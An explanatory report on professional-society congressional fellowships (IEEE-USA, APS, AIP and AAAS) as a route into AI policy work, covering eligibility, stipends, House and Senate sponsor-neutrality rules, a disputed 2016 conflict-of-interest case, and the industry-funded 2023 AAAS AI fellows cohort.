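# Professional-society congressional fellowships as a route into AI policy

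## How the IEEE-USA, APS and AIP fellowships work

A congressional fellow works temporarily in an office of the US Congress while an outside sponsor pays them. Scientific and engineering societies have sponsored fellows since 1973, usually one or two people each for a year at a time. The sponsors include IEEE-USA, which serves the US members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE); the American Physical Society (APS), a membership society for physicists; and the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a federation of physical-science societies. Most of their fellows train with those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the general scientific society that publishes *Science* and runs the much larger Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF). These fellowships are one way into Congress for people with technical backgrounds who want to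 work on AI policy, as is TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists there.

A fellow's work depends a good deal on the office that hosts them. A personal office serves one senator or representative and has to cover whatever that member votes on, so each aide handles several unrelated subjects. Aides brief the member, meet constituents and lobbyists, and seek other offices' support for the member's bills. A committee's staff cover one field in more depth. They write and revise the bills that fall to the committee, prepare its hearings and question the agencies it oversees. Fellows do ordinary staff work in either place, and IEEE-USA compares their assignments and responsibility to those of legislative assistants. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) reports that its past fellows have done every type of work that permanent staff normally do, from helping to prepare major parts of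 authorization bills (which set up or renew federal programmes) to writing press releases and speeches. Fellows can't count on spending the year purely on their own specialism, as AIP wants people who can handle "varied assignments, both technical and non-technical".

### The 1973 programme and its two purposes

Four societies started the programme. In 1973 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers already had a fellow working in Congress, APS and AAAS were choosing their first fellows, and IEEE was selecting its own, according to Scribner and Shoaf's *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows*, a 1977 *Physics Today* article by an AAAS manager and an APS official. Several members of Congress had urged the societies to act. By the article's conservative estimate, about half of one per cent of professional legislative staff in the early 1970s had technical training at the level of a PhD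 or a medical degree. The first class had seven fellows, according to AAAS's *Program History*.

The founders wrote down two purposes, which people in the programme nicknamed "arrogant" and "humble". The arrogant purpose was to supply Congress with expertise it lacked. The humble one was to teach scientists how policy gets made, on the view that they had a lot to learn, and to let them take that knowledge back to their colleagues.

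IEEE-USA still lists nearly the same aims, but the balance between them seems to be shifting. In 2024 it told applicants that the primary purpose was "a unique educational experience for the fellow", and that members of Congress wanted breadth rather than specific technical expertise. By 2026 it had dropped the first statement and changed the second to say that members want both. It has also added a fellowship for specialists in the electric grid, its only congressional fellowship that recruits by technical field. That is a move towards the arrogant purpose, although IEEE-USA has not reserved a place for AI.

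The founders did not expect the societies to pay forever. Scribner and Shoaf describe the programme as partly a seed that would take five to seven years to germinate, after which Congress might hire scientists directly and perhaps start its own fellowship. Hiring did pick up, and by 1977 there were about 50 identifiable scientists among some 6,000 professional legislative staff. Of the 37 fellows who had finished by that January, 18 had gone into public policy or public service. The physicists were especially likely to stay, with ten of 17 taking permanent staff jobs. But Scribner and Shoaf already doubted that Congress would ever run a fellowship, and half a century later the societies are still paying. Congress has mostly offered thanks, in a concurrent resolution in 1976 and, as AIP (2003) reported, in a House resolution for the thirtieth anniversary.

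Twelve sponsors backed 18 fellows in 1977–78, and AAAS now works with roughly 30 societies. AIP began its sponsorship in 1988, by its own account, although APS's *Congressional Science Fellowship* page credits APS and AIP jointly with establishing the fellowship in 1973.

### Who selects, who trains and who directs the work

Applicants often confuse IEEE-USA with AAAS, which IEEE-USA blames on how the two programmes publicise themselves. The confusion is understandable, because AAAS both selects and supports its own fellows and runs an umbrella programme for fellows selected by other societies. Applicants for the IEEE-USA fellowship must apply to IEEE-USA, under its criteria. An application to AAAS does not count, and IEEE-USA tells applicants, "Do not apply to AAAS". AGU likewise "selects, sponsors and supports" its own fellows while AAAS coordinates, according to AGU's *Review Process*,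 and it does so through a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience.

AAAS supports a society's fellows mainly through an orientation each September. The societies call it a two-week course; AAAS's *2025-2026 Professional Development Calendar* (2025) scheduled the 2025 orientation for 2 to 11 September. It introduces fellows to the legislative process, the federal budget and current issues in science policy, and AAAS briefs them on the openings it knows of. For later in the year, AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff* lists skills workshops in policy, communications and leadership, a midyear career conference and a summit at the end of the fellowship year.

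The host office directs the fellow's daily work, not the society or AAAS. AAAS's *Step 7*, the agreement in its 2023 application form, makes fellows responsible to the office in which they work and to the ethics rules of that chamber, and requires them to be "free agents" in deciding which placement to accept. A society can therefore pay for a year of a fellow's time but not choose the office, and separate rules limit what it may gain from the fellowship. The fellow is not the society's employee. The stipend is a fixed sum, not a salary, and neither IEEE-USA nor Congress provides insurance or other benefits.

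The umbrella programme has shrunk by almost half in the past two years, with all of the net loss in placements outside Congress. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives a class of 148 for 2025–26, of whom 38 were to serve in Congress and 102 in the executive branch. AAAS counted 281 fellows in 2024–25 and 276 in 2023–24, when the congressional contingent was also 38. Some of the gap may close, since AAAS notes that delays in security clearances make the class size fluctuate in the first months.

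Six of the 38 congressional fellows were AI specialists in a cohort that AAAS started in 2023. The other 32 places were shared between around 30 partner societies and AAAS's other fellows, so a typical society is unlikely to have more than one. The size of the AAAS programme therefore doesn't mean that an applicant has good odds at any particular society.

There seems to be no public count yet for 2026–27, but the congressional fellowships are continuing. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* list for that year still includes a manager for them. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) describes two changes to the application round. AAAS let people apply directly to the renamed AI cohort, and it opened applications for Pathways to Policy, which places scientists in think tanks, nonprofits and companies. Six people tried out Pathways in 2025–26. Neither change affects how a society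 picks its own fellow.

### From application to placement at IEEE-USA

IEEE-USA describes its procedure in more detail than APS or AIP does. Applicants begin with a written application, and they need an active IEEE membership to open the form. All materials for the 2026–27 year were due by 9 January 2026.

A committee of six volunteers reads the applications. At least three are former fellows, and IEEE-USA picks all six for their knowledge of Washington and the legislative process. The committee considers education, professional experience, public service, volunteer work for IEEE, communication skills, the applicant's goals for the year and general suitability, which for IEEE-USA includes flexibility and open-mindedness. These criteria have no fixed weights. Policy experience helps but isn't required.

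The committee chooses finalists, typically three to five for each place, and IEEE-USA pays to fly them to Washington for an in-person interview. The committee may allow a virtual interview in extenuating circumstances, but it will not change the date. The committee then recommends candidates to the IEEE-USA board, which has the final say, and the offer goes out immediately after the board decides. Once the candidate accepts, the two sides finalise a fellowship agreement. The fellow must move to the Washington area by early September and cannot work remotely.

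At this point the fellow has a stipend but no job. They attend the AAAS orientation, then visit congressional offices to offer their services. Interested offices usually interview them at least once before making an offer, and the fellow chooses among the offers. IEEE-USA likens this to an ordinary job search, except that the office pays nothing for the fellow and only has to provide workspace. It also says that openings have always outnumbered available fellows, probably mostly because fellows are free to the office. Still, some offices do not want a fellow at all, and others want a particular expertise.

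The arrangement has barely changed since the 1970s. Scribner and Shoaf describe fellows as responsible for finding their own placements, with AAAS surveying Congress each year for openings and the fellow and the office agreeing on the final match. A fellow set on AI policy can therefore seek out an office that is busy with AI bills, and the society cannot send them anywhere else. But nobody guarantees that such an office will want them, and they will already have moved to Washington by the time they find out.

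The fellowship year runs from 1 September to 31 August. IEEE-USA can lengthen or shorten it at the host office's request, but it pays nothing for extra months and reduces the stipend for missing ones. Most fellows from universities return to them. Those from industry return to their old company, move to its Washington office or join a new employer, and a few take permanent posts in Congress or an agency. One former fellow served for years as staff director of what is now the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. IEEE-USA has surveyed its alumni and reports that many found the year a stepping stone to a more rewarding career, but it gives no percentages, so it is unclear how common the move into policy is.

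### One fellow's year

APS News' *Applying physics to national security on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes physicist Ryan Nesselrodt's APS fellowship in the personal office of John Garamendi, a Democratic representative from California. Nesselrodt worked on defence, energy, nuclear weapons and infrastructure, and helped write amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. One amendment, on the risks of integrating AI with nuclear weapons systems, led to a Defense Department report to Congress. Another called for a study on reusing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

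Much of his other work had less to do with physics. He organised briefings and gathered support for a shipbuilding bill, and condensed long reports into summaries that Garamendi had time to read. He had one or two meetings on a light day and ten or eleven on a busy one, and the office once met every water agency in California in a single day. Nesselrodt calls the job "chaos management". He stayed in the office for a short extension after the fellowship, and he hopes to remain in policy, either on a congressional staff or at a think tank.

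This is a sponsor's profile of its own fellow, and the praise in it comes from his host office, so a favourable account is to be expected. It is good evidence that a society fellow can end up working on AI legislation without belonging to any AI programme, but weaker evidence of how much difference the fellow made. William Moomaw, an AAAS fellow in the 1970s who had a key role in Congress's action on ozone and fluorocarbons, told Scribner and Shoaf that so many people shape a bill before it becomes law that it is often impossible to recognise one's own contribution. Arthur Silverstein, a fellow in 1976–77, thought that some of a fellow's most important work might be preventing things, such as a badly timed hearing or an ill-considered position, and there is little of that for a profile to record.

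### Eligibility, pay and deadlines

The three societies differ most in their degree and citizenship requirements. The table gives the latest terms for each. The APS terms are for 2026–27 and come from *Now Open*, which Cooper (2025) circulated to physicists at the University of Illinois. The IEEE-USA degree rule comes from its 2024 guidance.

| | IEEE-USA | APS | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | PhD or master's in science, engineering, computing or an allied field | PhD or master's in physics or a closely related field | PhD in physics or a field close to the physical sciences |
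| Work experience | None with a PhD; five years full-time with a master's | None with a PhD; three years with a master's | No minimum |
| Membership | IEEE | APS, with a record of active engagement | Any AIP member society |
| Citizenship | US citizens | US citizens | US citizens and permanent residents |
| Stipend | $95,000 | $88,992 | $91,000 |
| Allowances | $5,000 for relocation; orientation costs | Relocation, professional travel, health insurance premiums | $3,000 for relocation or other costs; capped refunds for travel and health insurance |
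| Congressional places | Two fellows in 2025–26 | One a year | Two a year |
| Latest known deadline | 9 January 2026 | 4 November 2025 | 1 December 2026 |

For people who work on AI, the first row probably matters more than the money. A machine-learning engineer with a master's degree and five years in industry can apply to IEEE-USA but not to AIP, and to APS only if the degree is in physics or a closely related field. IEEE-USA counts only full-time, relevant professional work towards the five years, which excludes internships and graduate research posts. In exceptional cases, its committee can waive the degree requirement for somebody with compensating experience. AIP is the only one of the three open to a physicist with a green card.

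IEEE-USA pays the largest stipend but leaves fellows to find their own health insurance, while APS and AIP contribute to the premiums, so the overall packages differ less than the stipends do. IEEE-USA forbids fellows to earn other income or keep working for a previous employer, although it accepts that many employers will continue a fellow's benefits. AIP is willing to discuss, case by case, letting a fellow on sabbatical or leave keep drawing a salary from their employer. This difference could determine which fellowship a mid-career applicant from a well-paid field chooses.

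APS and AIP share an online application system, and candidates can apply to either or both. The two societies have separate selection committees and different requirements. AIP requires three letters of recommendation at the outset, whereas APS, in its 2024 round, asked for one and requested two more only from semi-finalists.

Other societies' fellowships differ from these in stipend, eligibility and start date. The American Mathematical Society's *AMS Congressional Fellowship* offers the highest stipend among them, $108,162 for 2026–27, to US citizens with a doctorate in the mathematical sciences who are not federal employees. The Geological Society of America's *Apply to CSF* page lists a stipend of $85,000 plus allowances for 2027–28. That fellowship is open to permanent residents and accepts a master's degree plus five years of experience in place of a PhD. A grant from the US Geological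 Survey, a federal agency, covers part of the cost. Optica, the optics society, runs its fellowship with the Materials Research Society. Its *Congressional Fellowships* page has the loosest nationality rule, requiring only authorisation to work in the United States. Applicants also need a PhD, a research record in optics or materials, and membership of either society. Some fellowships do not start in September. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Congressional Fellowship applications due* (2025), the society planned to send two fellows at $95,000 each from January to December 2026. ASA, CSSA, and SSSA's *Congressional Science Fellowship*, for agronomists and for crop and soil scientists, begins in August.

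Most deadlines fall between November and January, about eight to ten months before the work starts. AIP's latest window closed on 1 December 2026 and Optica's on 4 December. APS closed its recent rounds in early November, so its competition for 2027–28 is probably over too. IEEE-USA's will close in early January 2027 if it repeats last year's date, and the Geological Society of America is taking applications until 24 January. The American Geosciences Institute's *Fellowships* page listed a deadline of 26 January for the last round. The agronomy, crop and soil societies' fellowship has the latest deadline of the group. In 2026 it accepted applications until 30 April for a start that August.

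## Rules against working for the sponsor's benefit, and a disputed case from 2016

A society doesn't choose its fellow's host office or direct the work there, but it may have a stake in the bills the fellow works on. Both chambers of Congress and some sponsors therefore have rules on sponsor neutrality, the principle that a fellow's work in Congress must not benefit whoever pays the fellow. The rules leave much room for disagreement about what counts as a benefit, and the House and Senate word theirs differently.

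### The House ban and its exception

House fellowships are an exception to a ban on private support for members' offices. Since March 1977, Rule 24 has prohibited "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that tops up a member's official allowances. According to the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), which updates a 1990 letter to members, the commission that recommended the rule wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. A select committee soon extended the ban to free labour because it saw no logical difference between giving an office money and giving it somebody's services.

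On that reasoning, a fellow paid by a society would be a forbidden gift. The select committee therefore exempted internships, fellowships and similar programmes on two conditions. The programme must mainly educate the participant rather than help the office, and it must not give "undue advantage to special interest groups". Some sponsors' descriptions of their programmes fit the first condition poorly. IEEE-USA calls its programme educational, but it also tells applicants that passing on their knowledge to policymakers matters more than what they learn.

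The second condition limits a fellow's duties. Under the House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022), a chapter of the House Ethics Manual, an office should not give a fellow work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor or anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, including an employer. The only benefit allowed is broadening the fellow's own knowledge. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money to pay for them.

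The committee illustrates the limit with a scientist at a pharmaceutical company that runs a mid-career fellowship. She offers to work for the House Science Committee for a year while the company keeps paying her salary. The Science Committee may accept, as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. This example is looser than the rule, which also covers indirect benefits. An office could therefore cite the example to justify keeping its fellow on a bill that would indirectly benefit the sponsor, even though a critic could object that the rule forbids it.

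The manual's definition of a fellow also doesn't quite fit the societies' fellows. It covers someone in a mid-career programme whose sponsoring employer continues their usual pay. A society fellow gets a stipend from a body that isn't their employer, and may have come straight from a PhD. This probably makes little difference in practice. In another of the committee's examples, a member may take on a foreign "visiting fellow" who lives on a stipend from an educational programme, as long as her duties benefit neither the programme nor her home country.

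Enforcement is a bigger weakness. The House Ethics Committee expects paid fellows to follow the same code of conduct and gift rule as House employees, but concedes that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ. It recommends that offices get fellows to agree to conduct themselves creditably. The member may have to answer for a fellow's misconduct. None of the past cases the committee lists involves a fellow from a scientific society. They all concern members who relied on volunteers or outside advisers, such as one whose former chief of staff kept managing the member's schedule for 18 months after resigning.

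### The Senate's conflict rule and its paperwork

The Senate has the same basic ban, in its Rule 38, and the same exception for educational programmes. The supervising senator decides whether a programme qualifies. The Senate Ethics Committee's definition, in a 2021 guide for office administrators, fits professional-society fellowships better because it covers anybody who holds a fellowship from an outside body such as a foundation.

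The Senate's conflict rule restricts the subjects a fellow may work on, whether or not anybody benefits. The Senate Ethics Committee's current guidance, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, bars fellows funded mainly by "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to the funder's interest. Read literally, that might not cover professional societies. But in the questions and answers on the same page, the committee says that a fellow funded by any outside entity may not work on issues related to "the interest(s) of that entity". Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict between their Senate duties and their responsibilities to a sponsor.

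U.S. Senate Rule 41, *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*, prohibits an office from using a person's full-time services for more than 90 days in a calendar year unless the person is a government employee or agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct. If someone works there for more than four weeks on outside pay, their supervisor must report the source and amount of the money when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves. People who normally work less than eight hours a week are exempt.

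Most society fellows don't have to disclose their own finances. The requirement starts at a pay rate of $150,160 (the 2025 figure), far above the stipends that IEEE-USA, APS and AIP pay.

### What the sponsors add

IEEE-USA requires its fellows to be free of influence from IEEE and from past employers, and its ban on outside income supports this. The only service fellows must provide to IEEE-USA is periodic reports meant to educate other engineers. The society has a separate ethics policy for fellows. In 2017, responding to criticism of the programme, IEEE-USA said it played no role in assignments, gave fellows no management direction and had "only minimal contact" with them during the year.

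Policy 7.200 of IEEE's own policy manual, however, governs the congressional fellows programme but contains no rule on conflicts of interest in the January 2017 edition (IEEE, 2017). It commits the IEEE-USA board to selecting at least two fellows a year, ensuring they receive "necessary technical support", helping them secure a suitable assignment and publicising the programme's impact. Its list of reasons for having fellows begins with the value to IEEE. Helping fellows find an assignment is hard to reconcile with playing no role in assignments, unless the help amounts to paying for the AAAS orientation. Under a neighbouring policy, IEEE-USA is to support legislative and other objectives that would improve the business climate and create jobs for engineers. IEEE's declared interests in legislation are therefore broad, though none of this shows that it has steered a fellow.

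AIP allows some fellows to keep drawing a salary from their employer, which creates a different problem because two organizations then pay the fellow. A professor on paid leave who works in a House office should avoid duties that would benefit either the university or AIP. In the Senate, the salary could also put the fellow over the financial disclosure threshold. IEEE-USA avoids most of these problems by banning outside pay, although a fellow whose old company continues their health insurance still has a tie to that company.

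### The nuclear fellow and the 2016 energy bill

Benjamin Reinke, a nuclear engineer, was the American Nuclear Society's fellow for 2016 and joined the staff of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources early that year. The committee was working on the Energy Policy Modernization Act, a broad bill on which 516 organisations reported lobbying in 2016. In 2018 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonpartisan watchdog group, alleged that Reinke's work on the bill looked like a conflict of interest.

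POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* bases its case on public records. The society paid Reinke $60,000 that year. It had lobbied on a separate nuclear bill, which became an amendment and supplied many of the energy bill's nuclear sections. The society's policy positions called for public-private partnerships to build prototype reactors and for research on advanced reactors at Energy Department sites. The energy bill would have permitted such partnerships and let the department's sites host privately funded test reactors. The society endorsed the energy bill after the Senate approved a nuclear amendment. When the bill passed the Senate in April 2016, Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked Reinke by name, among other staff. POGO concluded that the bill would probably have benefited the society's members and that Reinke's work on it appeared to violate Senate ethics rules.

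POGO could not show which sections Reinke had worked on, and said it was not accusing the society of deliberately using him to manipulate legislation. The bill never became law because the two chambers did not agree on a final version, so any benefit was hypothetical. The society told POGO that it had an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows while they were in Congress and complied with all relevant ethics laws and regulations. Reinke did not respond to POGO. POGO reported no ruling by the Senate Ethics Committee.

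The most useful evidence is *2017 ANS Congressional Fellow* (Reinke, 2016), a post that Reinke wrote for the society's website during the fellowship and that POGO quoted in part. He said that his committee position let him focus on nuclear, national laboratory and general Energy Department issues. He also said that he had already worked on the energy bill and several amendments, and that he planned to organise oversight hearings on nuclear matters. He doesn't identify the sections either, but the post makes it hard to believe that he stayed away from nuclear policy.

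Whether that broke the rules depends on their wording. The Senate manual, as POGO quoted it in 2016, barred work on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" funding the fellow. The society is a scientific organisation with about 11,000 members from companies, universities and government agencies, so it doesn't clearly count as an industry. But under the manual, fellows also had to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and POGO's case is stronger on that point, because the society was lobbying for nuclear provisions while its fellow helped with the bill that contained them. Under the broader wording in the committee's current guidance, a similar placement would be hard to defend.

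The same bill offers a clearer example of what the rules are meant to prevent. A fellow from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked on it for Senator Maria Cantwell while still on the laboratory's staff, at a salary of $90,868. The bill would have authorised $50 million to help companies and universities use the national laboratories. POGO could not tell whether the fellow had worked on those provisions, but the fellow's sponsor was also their employer and had federal money at stake, which is rarely true of a society.

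POGO had made a weaker allegation about IEEE-USA two years earlier. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* (2016) describes a 2014–15 fellow in Senator Bob Casey's office who worked on a bill to promote electric charging and clean-fuel stations along interstate highways. IEEE-USA's energy recommendations called for much the same. But the fellow had wanted to work on climate change before applying, and a society with views on many parts of energy policy is bound to agree with many energy bills. Casey's office told POGO that it did not let fellows from outside government work on any issue that could conflict with their organisation.

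One objection to POGO's reading is that it would stop fellows from working on the subjects they know best. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress, Stretton replied that the programmes exist to educate the fellows, not to supply free labour. That view is consistent with the exceptions in both chambers' rules, but much less so with the societies' founding aim of supplying Congress with expertise it lacked.

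Host offices seem to have agreed with the founders. The American Nuclear Society's *2019 ANS Congressional Fellow reports on energy policy work in the House* describes a fellow at the House Science Committee, which was preparing legislation to reauthorise the Energy Department's nuclear programmes. The committee then hired the fellow. The society's *Midterm updates from 2025 ANS Congressional Fellows* (2025) reports that Mike Woosley, a fellow in Senator Chris Coons's personal office, estimated that he spent more than half his time working directly on nuclear issues. Woosley had helped to introduce three nuclear bills by August. The society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* (2026) also describes work on bills about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and about the agreements that govern nuclear trade with other countries. The society presents this work as an achievement,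 so it presumably doesn't think the work breaks the rules.

### How often fellows and offices file the forms

POGO measured compliance in the Senate by searching the Senate Office of Public Records for forms from the fellows named in AAAS's online alumni directory, which listed 230 Senate placements for 2008 to 2018. It found at least one of the two required forms for 42 per cent of the fellows, and both for 30 per cent. In 2017–18, it found both forms for half of 26 fellowships. The rates for American Political Science Association fellows over a similar period were slightly lower, at 37 per cent for at least one form and 26 per cent for both.

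AAAS told POGO that the directory was incomplete, but the gap is too large for that to explain. A missing form is not evidence of a conflict of interest, and the supervisor is responsible for one of the two forms, so the fellow may not be at fault. AAAS said that it discussed ethics in general terms at orientation and organised a half-day session for congressional fellows, typically led by staff of the House and Senate ethics committees. It also said congressional staff helped fellows submit the forms.

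POGO's figures for IEEE-USA call for more caution. In its 2016 report, POGO counted 87 congressional alumni since 1974, just under half of them in Senate offices, and found no filings for 76 per cent of the Senate group. But the forms it reviewed dated back only to 1988, so POGO may have counted earlier fellows as missing even if their offices had filed.

The forms on file often omit the source of the money or the amount. Among 442 reports from April 2016 to July 2018, about 14 per cent omitted the source and about 14 per cent the amount. For 1988 to 2016, POGO first put these gaps at 27 and 24 per cent, then at 16 and 17 per cent in its 2018 report. The later figures may cover only the supervisors' reports, whereas the first count covered all 2,014 forms on file. Some completed forms are also misleading. An IEEE-USA fellow in Senator Jon Tester's office in 2010–11 listed AAAS as the source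 of pay instead of the society that was paying.

Such a check is not possible in the House, because it kept no records of fellows or their sponsors. AAAS's directory listed 106 House fellows for the same decade. Stretton asked the House to adopt the Senate's disclosure rules, and asked both chambers to put the forms online and bar former fellows from lobbying their old office for a year. The 2022 House manual does not require anyone to report fellows' pay.

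POGO was a sponsor when it published its second report, with two fellows on House committees, but it ran the programme only in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend and supervising office, limited its conversations with fellows to pay and administration, and made finalists disclose their affiliations, which led some fellows to sell assets or withdraw from certain work. Stretton called these rules the "gold standard" and said they had not been an undue burden. This is a sponsor's assessment of its own rules after two years, but the programme does show that a small organisation can run a stricter scheme.

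### If an IEEE-USA fellow had to draft a bill on AI standards

Suppose a host office asks an IEEE-USA fellow to draft a bill allowing federal agencies to buy an AI system only if it meets a published technical standard of a kind that IEEE produces. IEEE-USA is a unit of IEEE. According to IEEE SA's *Government Engagement*, IEEE's standards arm also connects policymakers with its standards work. IEEE would gain influence from the bill, and probably sales.

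An IEEE-USA fellow in a House office should not draft a bill that names IEEE's standards, because it would benefit the sponsor directly. The rule also covers a bill that accepts standards from any recognised body, since IEEE would still benefit indirectly, although an office could cite the pharmaceutical example and argue that only direct benefits matter. The member makes the decision and can ask the House Ethics Committee for guidance. If the member gets it wrong, there may be no public record that an IEEE-USA fellow was in the office.

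A Senate office has less room to argue, because the broader wording covers any outside entity that funds a fellow, even if IEEE is not a company or an industry in the ordinary sense. Technical standards are clearly among IEEE's interests, so the fellow should not work on the standards provision at all, even to argue for weakening it. The fellow would also have agreed in writing to the code of conduct after 90 days, and the supervisor's reports should show $95,000 from IEEE-USA. If the reports named AAAS instead, as in Tester's office, a reader would have no reason to suspect a conflict.

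IEEE-USA's rule requires the fellow to be free of IEEE's influence, so the fellow shouldn't ask IEEE's standards staff how to word the bill. IEEE could still send the office suggestions, because the Senate lets outside organisations volunteer legislative language as long as senators and their staff do not direct them to do Senate work. Another aide should handle that correspondence. If the fellow used to work for a company that tests AI products against such standards, the fellow must also be independent of that company and may not receive outside income from it.

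Whether the fellow could work on the rest of the bill is less clear. A section requiring agencies to report AI failures would bring IEEE no evident benefit, so the House rule would seem to allow work on it. The Senate rule could forbid even that if "interests" meant every field in which IEEE's members work, but then an IEEE-USA fellow could hardly work on AI, energy or telecommunications in the Senate. Senate offices evidently read the rule more narrowly, since Woosley spent half of 2025 on nuclear policy. A fellow in this position would do best to get the senator's decision in writing before drafting anything, and to ask the Senate Ethics Committee if the answer is unclear.

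## The AAAS artificial intelligence fellows of 2023 and the debate over who pays

In 2023 AAAS placed six AI specialists in Senate offices, and five technology companies covered about a third of the cost. Senators were then deciding how to regulate those companies. The ethics rules of both chambers deal mainly with the sponsor that pays a fellow and are much less clear about companies that fund the sponsor.

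### Two months from proposal to Senate

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, suggested the cohort to AAAS's chief executive, Sudip Parikh, over dinner in July 2023. AAAS agreed within weeks, gave candidates two weeks to apply and received over 130 applications for six places. One of the fellows chosen was Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) writes that she had her panel interview on 15 August, received the job offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. By comparison, IEEE-USA's fellowship starts nearly eight months after its application deadline.

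AAAS ran the 2023 AI cohort itself, and no professional society selected its fellows. A consortium of companies, foundations, nonprofits and individual donors paid for the cohort. A professional society's fellow could work on AI that same year and attend the same orientation without belonging to the cohort or receiving any of its money.

Five of the six fellows had PhDs. Wagstaff had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Serena Booth had a new doctorate from MIT, and Cynthia Bailey taught computer science at Stanford. Eoghan Stafford came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Rebecca Voglewede from the National Institutes of Health. Soribel Feliz had worked for Microsoft, Meta and the State Department. Wagstaff also lists Google among Booth's affiliations, so two of the six had ties to companies helping pay for the cohort.

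### What the fellows did and where they went

Wagstaff joined the personal office of Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former astronaut. She analysed AI bills, developed ideas for new ones, met with companies and federal agencies, and trained Kelly's staff to use AI. Although she was recruited for AI, Oregon State University, where she taught, reported that she also worked on aviation and commercial space because of her NASA background.

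Her best-documented project is the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to write a national strategy for AI literacy and run a public campaign on what AI can do, where it fails and how to use it safely. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff describes helping to research and draft the bill and build support for it in both chambers. Kelly and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced it on 30 July 2024, about a month before her fellowship ended. A House version followed in September, after she was due to leave. In May 2025, four senators introduced a bill that merged the Consumers LEARN AI Act with another on AI education.

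Booth worked for the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she says she will explain how legislation differs from regulation and how the job shaped her research agenda. She stayed longer than a year, and the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, lists her fellowship as 2023 to 2025.

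Booth, Bailey and Wagstaff all went on to university posts. Booth is an assistant professor at Brown University, where she was the main instructor of a summer school on AI policy. The school taught 20 graduate students and then took them to Washington to meet members of Congress, according to the Watson School's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*. Stanford University's *Cynthia Bailey* lists Bailey as a senior lecturer. Wagstaff advises Oregon State's libraries on AI and sits on the US policy committee of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. This work serves what the founders of the 1973 programme called the humble purpose of taking knowledge of policymaking back to other scientists. The three careers are less encouraging for fellows who hope the year will lead to a permanent job in government. However, there is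 less public information about Stafford, Feliz and Voglewede, and the three academics may not be typical.

AAAS has selected a new cohort every year since. The 2024–25 cohort included Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist who, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024), was to work for the majority staff of the Senate Appropriations subcommittee on energy and water. The post suited Turner-Evans, who was already worried about how much energy AI models need. For 2025–26, Wood (2025) reports, AAAS chose six fellows from more than 230 candidates, or about one in 38, compared with about one in 22 earlier. One of the six, the cybersecurity researcher Guenevere Chen, went to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office.

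AAAS may have planned to move on to other subjects. In late 2024 its fellowship director asked alumni what the next rapid response cohort should focus on (AAAS, 2024). AAAS stayed with AI and dropped "rapid response" from the name. For 2026–27 it also invited people to nominate colleagues, including those in industry, according to a Vanderbilt University notice to its researchers.

### The companies' money and Open Philanthropy's

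Politico reported on the cohort's funding on 3 December 2023, and Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* summarises the report. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had together provided about 35 per cent of the money, roughly the cost of two fellows. Google and OpenAI had never funded an AAAS technology programme before.

Mundie told Politico that the cohort was a personal initiative and that he had not discussed it with any company he worked for. He had told "friends" about it, and they decided for themselves whether to give. He also contributed a small sum himself. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they wanted to help Congress understand the technology.

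The critics objected to the funding arrangement and did not accuse any particular fellow of misconduct. Tim Stretton of POGO said it was never good for companies to fund congressional staff. He saw a conflict of interest whenever fellows work in offices that write laws benefiting the companies or industries that directly or indirectly fund them. Sarah Myers West, an AI policy researcher, argued that technology companies had long used their wealth to gain an unfair advantage.

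AAAS replied that the companies could not influence which fellows it hired or where they worked, but conceded that the mix of donors was unusual. Congressional officials said they lacked the money and staff to do without such help.

Two months earlier, Politico had raised a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with Silicon Valley backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, recounts that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

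Critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards the long-term risks of AI and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner, but the placements alone don't show this. Blumenthal's committee had recently announced plans to license AI. Licensing would restrict the companies, though it can also favour large firms that can afford to comply. Lazzaro calls the influence covert, but that seems too strong, because Open Philanthropy has published its fellows' names, backgrounds and placements on its website.

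### Whether independent selection is enough

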